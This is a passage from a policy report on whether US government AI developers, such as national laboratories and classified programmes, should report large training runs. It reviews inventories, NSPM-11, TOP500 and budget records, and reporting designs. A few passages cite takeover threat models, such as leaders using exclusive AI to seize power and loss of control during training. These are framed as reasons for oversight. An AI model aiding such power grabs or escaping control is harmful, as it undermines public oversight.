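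As a result, the Department of Energy had to list a commercial alert tool in its AI inventory but would not have to list a research model with a trillion parameters. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026) describes the entry for the tool, which comes from Dataminr and alerts officials to incidents near nuclear weapons sites and other department facilities. The department gave no information on how it managed the tool's risks. The *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* sends readers to other pages for the department's work on foundation models.

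Even when an agency lists a model, the form has no fields for most of the information the order required, including training operations, the size of a cluster and who holds the weights. The agency reports whether it or a vendor developed the system, what data trained it and whether the system has security approval to operate. For deployed AI with serious effects on people's rights or safety, the agency also reports whether anyone tested the system beforehand. That question is multiple choice, so the agency can answer it without describing any results.

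The OMB memorandum covers model weights mainly to encourage sharing. Agencies must share with the rest of the government the models and weights behind the custom AI they use, unless the law, a contract or a security risk prevents it. Where practicable, they must also publish their AI code. Sharing may save money, but it creates more copies of the weights, and OMB does not ask for a central record of who has them, information that companies were asked to provide under Section 4.2.

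### Records that laboratories do have to keep

According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), all the national laboratories and the department's other contractors must announce their software on DOE CODE, a public search service. The office that runs the service also collects the classified and unclassified results of the department's research.

The requirement to announce software probably covers more of the laboratories' AI work than the inventories do, because it includes research. A team that trains a protein model would normally have to announce the software it wrote, but it is less clear whether a file of weights counts as software. An announcement also comes after the work, and the training code doesn't show how long it ran or on how many chips.

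The Department of Energy plan also bears on the legal status of the laboratories, because it allows "non-governmental entities such as national labs and contractors" to speak to the department's AI governance board but not to take part in its decisions. A label in a plan about meetings would not decide a case about the order, but it does show that the department doesn't consider its laboratories federal agencies for every purpose.

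The Department of Energy's *DOE GenAI Policy* similarly covers departmental staff, including those stationed at laboratories, but leaves contractors under existing policies such as federal information-security law. A contractor that operates a laboratory can therefore fall outside the government's AI rules because it is private, and outside bills about AI companies because its work is not commercial enough.

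### National security systems

The inventories leave out the programmes the public knows least about. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit one, and no agency has to list AI that is part of a national security system. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) explains that such systems include those used for intelligence, codebreaking, military command and weapons, and those that handle classified information. A model that Livermore trained for classified weapons work could fall outside the inventory because a contractor runs the laboratory, because the work is research and because the system is classified.

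Despite these exemptions, the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD 2024* (2024) mentions an internal inventory of AI uses, in line with the requirements for other agencies. If the department has maintained it, its leaders have a record that the public can't see. That record would still omit a large training run that had not yet produced anything usable.

In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum, known as NSM-25, that began separate rules for AI in national security systems. The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the memorandum as fulfilling an instruction in Executive Order 14110, but Trump's revocation of the order did not automatically end the memorandum. A companion document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, set out how agencies should manage the risks of AI in these systems.

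Trump replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded them immediately and gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new policy for AI in national security systems. The policy must contain "implementation and reporting requirements", but it is unclear what those requirements are or whether officials issued the policy on time.

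Under the memorandum, the policy should be as consistent as appropriate with OMB's rules for civilian agencies, which cover uses of AI. If the policy follows those rules closely, an intelligence agency would report that it uses a language model to translate intercepted messages, but might not have to report how it trained the model. A classified annex, also due by 3 September, could require much more.

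NSPM-11 certainly covers government developers, unlike most of the bills for companies. It applies to agencies that develop, deploy or use national security systems, and expressly lets them build AI internally when a commercial product would not be suitable. The Energy Secretary is among the officials to whom Trump addressed it. The memorandum also calls for work on several subjects that section 4.2 covered:

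- Computing: a plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities.
- Security: a joint strategy with basic protections for AI systems.
- Testing: standard methods for evaluating AI, at suitable levels of classification.

The first was due within 90 days and the others within 120, by 3 October. All three would give officials common methods or plans rather than reports on particular models. An agency could follow the testing standard without sending its results to another department. The memorandum also orders shared exchanges for AI models across secure networks, so more agencies may soon hold copies of the same weights.

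The administration and its critics disagree about NSM-25, but their positions concern how agencies use AI and don't settle whether an agency should have to disclose what it has trained. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House calls NSM-25 outdated and a burden on agencies that wanted to adopt AI. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum tells agencies very little about how to protect constitutional rights.

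Congress could impose a reporting duty on government developers through the annual defense authorization acts, which often contain AI provisions. The fiscal 2023 act created the inventories, and the fiscal 2026 act extended the DPA. No recent act is known to have revived section 4.2 for government developers. The Banks–Gillibrand bill is indirect evidence that the Defense Department lacks a similar requirement even for its contractors, since the senators would have had little reason to propose one that already existed.

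### The TOP500 list and budget documents

Public records are often a better source for the location and speed of government computers than a confidential report would have been. The TOP500 ranking gives each machine's site, maker, chips and performance. It includes El Capitan, which runs secret simulations, and smaller machines such as Lincoln Laboratory's TX-GAIN.

The ranking has two weaknesses as a substitute for the order's cluster reports. Owners choose whether to enter, so an agency that wants to hide a computer can stay out. The ranking also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which can be a poor guide to speed in AI training. AMD's MI300A chip is about 16 times faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit, and its newer MI350X is about 64 times faster. Two machines with the same peak 64-bit speed could therefore differ fourfold in 8-bit speed. If the entry names the chip, a reader can correct for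 this, but must look up the manufacturer's specification and calculate the 8-bit speed.

The Energy Department asks Congress for money to build supercomputers years ahead, and its public budget requests show what it wants to buy and roughly when. The requests rarely show whether a machine will be used to train AI models, because it costs the same whether scientists use it for climate simulations or to train one very large language model.

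A budget can also show that a promised programme has no dedicated funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request 2027 funding for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 requires it to create.

For intelligence agencies, the public sees little more than total spending, which is too large to reveal a single computing cluster. Rented computing is also hard to trace. An agency that trains a model in a commercial cloud has no machine to enter in the TOP500, and its budget may list the cost as an ordinary payment for services. The cloud company knows how much computing it supplied, but it no longer has an ongoing duty to report a large cluster.

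### What each kind of developer discloses in December 2026

The table covers federal duties and public records. "Classified programme" includes both the weapons laboratories' secret work and that of the intelligence agencies.

| Item in the order | Unclassified laboratory | Classified government programme | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Energy Department can ask; some project descriptions are public | Nothing public; internal reporting rules unknown | No standing duty; may discuss a model under development with the government |
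| Ownership and protection of weights | No regular report; Energy Department can inspect most records | Nothing public; internal security rules | No standing duty; pending Senate bill would cover large defense contractors |
| Safety-test results | No general duty; some published papers | Nothing public; standard test methods ordered in 2026 | Voluntary access for government cyber tests |
| Cluster existence and location | Usually public; also in the Genesis Mission inventory if available to the programme | Public for some weapons-laboratory machines | No standing duty; some company announcements |
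| Computing power | Usually calculable from public specifications | Calculable for announced machines only | No standing duty; some announcements and outside estimates |

BIS could still fill much of the company column with a DPA survey, while the laboratory column depends more on the Energy Department.

The emptiest cells are the first three for classified programmes. No published rule requires these programmes to report to another part of the government, mainly because the civilian inventories exempt them and the schemes for frontier models are written for private developers. Secrecy explains why the public has no answers, since a training plan could reveal what an intelligence agency hopes to do and a test result could reveal where its system fails. It doesn't explain the lack of a duty to report within government, because cleared officials can exchange secret reports, and NSPM-11 is written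 on the assumption that they will exchange secret models. NSPM-11's annex or the policy on reporting may already supply the missing entries in a form that outsiders will not see.

The entry on weights at unclassified laboratories is nearly empty because the Energy Department already has rights to most of its contractors' records and so has had little need for a regular report. Relying on those rights works while a laboratory trains small models for its own scientists. But under the Genesis Mission, laboratories are starting to hold customised copies of companies' models. To find every copy, the department would have to ask each laboratory and, in some cases, each visiting team.

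## Policy arguments over whether government developers should report

The case for requiring government developers to report their largest training runs is stronger than the case against it, but the Commerce Department would be a poor choice to receive reports on classified runs. Few people have published arguments on the question. Most reporting proposals cover companies, and most writing on government AI is about how agencies use it. Several of the arguments here are therefore inferences from the order and from federal rules on other dangerous technologies.

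### The President's power to ask

The simplest objection to making government developers report is that the government doesn't need a reporting requirement to learn about its own models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the order's requirements as a way to increase regulatory oversight, and the order applied that oversight to companies. The President could already tell the Energy Secretary to describe any model at a national laboratory. Nobody seems to have published this argument, but it follows from the order's purpose and the President's authority over departments.

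The reply is that a right to ask helps only officials who know what to ask about. Departments don't automatically see each other's work, so a Commerce official who tests company models for biological risks would have no routine way to learn that a weapons laboratory had trained a more capable model. A standing duty to report puts the burden on the developer, who knows about the training run.

*Training Compute Thresholds* also argues that reporting can pressure developers to take precautions, a benefit that has little to do with gathering facts. The order didn't require companies to secure their models or run red-team tests, but a company that reported doing neither would have looked irresponsible. A government laboratory that had to report to another department would feel some of the same pressure, though probably less, since it has no customers to lose.

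### Secrecy and cost

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that reporting schemes can create stores of information that attract attackers, and that military data centers may be particularly sensitive to disclosure. A central file on classified training runs would be an unusually good target because a spy who stole it could learn which agencies had trained which models, where the weights were and how well the agencies guarded them.

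The same work suggests most of the answer to this objection, which is to collect less, use secure channels and limit who can read the reports. The most dangerous item would be the description of a laboratory's security. A cleared inspector could read it at the laboratory and record only whether the security was adequate. The objection is weak for unclassified laboratories, because the location and size of most of their machines are public.

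Another objection is cost. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) warns that civil rules can make defense AI more expensive or riskier to develop. That is a fair concern about rules that delay a system, but a report needn't delay anything. The few hundred hours a year implied by BIS's estimate would also cost little compared with training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* put the price of renting enough computing for 10^26 operations at $100 million or more in early 2024.

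### Controls the laboratories already have

National laboratories already work under safety rules, security requirements and budgets that Congress has to approve. By November 2026, Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, had been asking Congress for more money for months, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). An official who needs money from Congress has good reason to answer legislators' questions.

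But because budget requests rarely show what a machine will be used to train, budget control can miss a large run entirely.

Auditors could look more closely, since each major agency has an inspector general with access to its records, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) doubts that either has enough technical expertise to test an AI developer's risk management. The research organisation Forethought says in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that legislatures often lack both access and capacity. It proposes strengthening the GAO's ability to audit AI in national security and letting whistleblowers in that field talk to Congress.

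If internal controls were enough to exempt government laboratories from reporting, they would also have exempted leading AI companies, which had their own safety and security teams while the order was in force but still had to report. A defender of an exemption could answer that a laboratory ultimately works for public officials, whereas a company works for its owners. That is a reason to trust the laboratory's motives, but it is little evidence that its tests are good.

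### Hazards and sheltering

The order was concerned with dangerous capabilities, such as help in making biological weapons. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter for finding models that might have such capabilities and need a closer look. This implies that it shouldn't matter who trained the model, since a thief could do as much harm with weights from a government lab such as Livermore as with the same weights from a company. The article doesn't make this argument about government developers itself.

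A government might reply that it deliberately builds some dangerous models for lawful reasons and never releases them. This answers the worry about malicious customers, but it is less convincing on theft or loss of control, which Hastings-Woodhouse points out could happen during training or internal use.

An exemption could also draw sensitive work into government facilities. A company that wanted to hide a project from the Commerce Department might move it to a government laboratory's computer under a partnership. This is an inference from the texts, and no example is known. Secrecy would be the only plausible motive, since avoiding the light paperwork would not have justified the move and the company might lose control of some records. The Genesis Mission makes such a move easier because companies and laboratories are already sharing models and computers.

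BIS has dealt with a similar problem in its rules for the treaty banning chemical weapons. *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* exempts Energy and Defense Department facilities, including those run by contractors, and lets other agencies opt out. The exemption doesn't cover a site that an agency owns but leases to a private company, if the company can decide independently how to use it. A similar clause in an AI rule would stop a company from using the government exemption to avoid reporting its own project, while still exempting the government's projects.

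The parallel rules on nuclear activities suggest that these rules are only a limited precedent for exempting government developers. The Department of Commerce also leaves Energy, Defense, State and CIA locations out of the nuclear rules. But according to BIS's Federal Register notice on those rules, the Energy and Defense Departments were issuing their own regulations to carry out other parts of the same agreement, so they still had obligations under it despite being exempt from Commerce's forms.

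### State-run projects and concentrated power

Some writers want outside scrutiny of government AI because the government itself might misuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a few leaders with exclusive access to very capable AI could seize power, because they would no longer need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. They recommend closer oversight of frontier AI projects and sharing the strongest systems among several parties. Forethought recommends drafting a template for a government-led project in advance, with mandatory external audits and oversight that works even when the project is classified. It concedes that safeguards may slow the government's adoption of AI, and favours those that reduce capability only slightly.

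Hastings-Woodhouse sets out the most detailed reporting scheme for a government developer, which would be a single federal project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. For comparison, Hastings-Woodhouse cites company frameworks with tests at every doubling (OpenAI), fourfold increase (Anthropic) or sixfold increase (Google DeepMind).

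Reporting at every doubling would differ greatly from the order's requirement. If a laboratory worked up gradually from the longest Mula runs on Aurora, at 3.1 × 10^22 operations, and its algorithms stayed the same, it would send 11 reports before reaching 10^26, where the order's general threshold would first have applied.

The recipients of the reports would include a board that Congress would authorize to forbid a larger training run. BIS's proposed rule included no such power. One model for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities and has up to five members, no more than three from one party. The department must give that board access and respond to its recommendations but can reject them, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse would make the AI board's decisions binding.

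Proposals based on compute thresholds treat government developers much less consistently. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a federal register of training runs above 10^25 operations by "companies operating in the US", wording that appears to exclude federal laboratories. *Taking control* (2023) proposes banning runs above 10^24 operations for everyone, including US laboratories, except a single multinational consortium backed by many governments. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes this consortium in more detail.

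*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the strictest proposal. It would bind countries as well as their companies, with monitoring of runs above 10^22 operations and a ban on those above 10^24. Its examples of clusters that need monitoring include "every supercomputer", and the longest Mula runs would exceed the lower limit. According to the draft, large secret state-run facilities probably don't exist yet but could undermine the agreement if governments built them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has a milder aim, which is for governments to know about the frontier runs within their countries and assess the risks of those runs. Taken literally, that would rule out unreported government runs.

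The wording of a reporting rule would matter a great deal if the government took over AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three possible routes to a national project: nationalising AI developers, starting an independent government project, or forming a public-private partnership. A rule for companies would probably cover the partnership but could miss the other two, so a team that had been reporting could stop once its employer was nationalised.

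### Three designs and one imagined run

Suppose that scientists employed by a laboratory's operating contractor plan to train a model that finds software flaws, using 2 × 10^26 operations and some classified data. The machine is in a government building and has as many chips as Solstice, but the vendor still owns it and the vendor's staff keep it running. At 35 per cent utilisation, training takes

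2 × 10^26 ÷ (2.25 × 10^20 × 0.35) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The table compares three ways to report this run, assuming in each case a new rule that clearly covers government developers.

| | Commerce, on company terms | Classified report to the White House or Congress | Published unclassified totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Contractor on the model, vendor on the cluster | Contractor, through the Energy Department | Energy Department, for all its laboratories |
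| What the recipient learns | Plans, security, weights and tests, if it can receive secrets | The same, including classified details | That government developers used a certain amount of computing |
| Main weakness | No working channel for classified reports | Depends on who receives it | Nothing about the model's dangers or security |

The Commerce design makes the best use of the vendor's information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains how owners of computing hardware can help governments see what AI developers are doing. The vendor might not know what the model was for, but it would know that the laboratory had used 100,000 chips for 29 days, or about 70 million chip-hours. Commerce could use that figure to check the contractor's count of operations.

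Any exemption would also be hard to apply to a vendor-owned machine. Under a test like the one in BIS's chemical rules, the machine would probably count as a government facility if the Energy Department leased it and the contractor ran it. It probably wouldn't if the vendor ran it and sold time to the laboratory among other customers. If the vendor kept the machine running but the laboratory decided which jobs to run, the rule would have to state which of these counts as operating it.

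The classified data are a bigger problem for this design, because without a secure channel the contractor could report little beyond the run's existence. Commerce may also be less independent than it looks. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the department's AI testing center were reporting informally to a White House office.

A classified report sent directly to the White House would avoid the problem of secure handling, and the President could require it without a new law. It would help officials spot duplicated work or weak security. But it would do almost nothing about the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because the President already commands the department training the model.

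Congress is a better recipient from that point of view. A lasting duty to report to it would need a law, although Forethought notes that the annual defense and intelligence bills offer a regular opportunity to pass one. Legislators' staff might struggle to interpret the safety tests in the imagined case, but a technical board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could do that for them if its members had clearances and it reported to Congress as well as to the President.

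Publishing totals is the design that takes the least work, and the only one that gives the public any information. The public most clearly needs that information where governments exempt themselves. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. ECNL, a civil-society group, sought to clarify the scope of this exclusion in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), while the law was still a draft. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions elsewhere, and observes that outsiders often can't tell whether rules are unpublished or don't exist.

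BIS's chemical rules offer a partial precedent. BIS combines some reports into national figures that don't identify individual sites, though those figures go to an international organisation. AI totals would need more care, because a total of 2 × 10^26 operations could be the single imagined run or 200 runs of 10^24, which would raise quite different concerns. The Energy Department would therefore also have to publish the number of runs above each threshold. If there were only one, the count would reveal its existence, but not its purpose or location. Publishing a year late would make that information less useful to a foreign intelligence service.

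For the imagined run, a classified report to a technical board that also answers to Congress, followed by a delayed public count, would be most useful. The vendor could still report the cluster to Commerce, since it isn't secret. Contractors could report unclassified runs to Commerce on the same terms as companies, because they are separate from the government and BIS would already have the forms.
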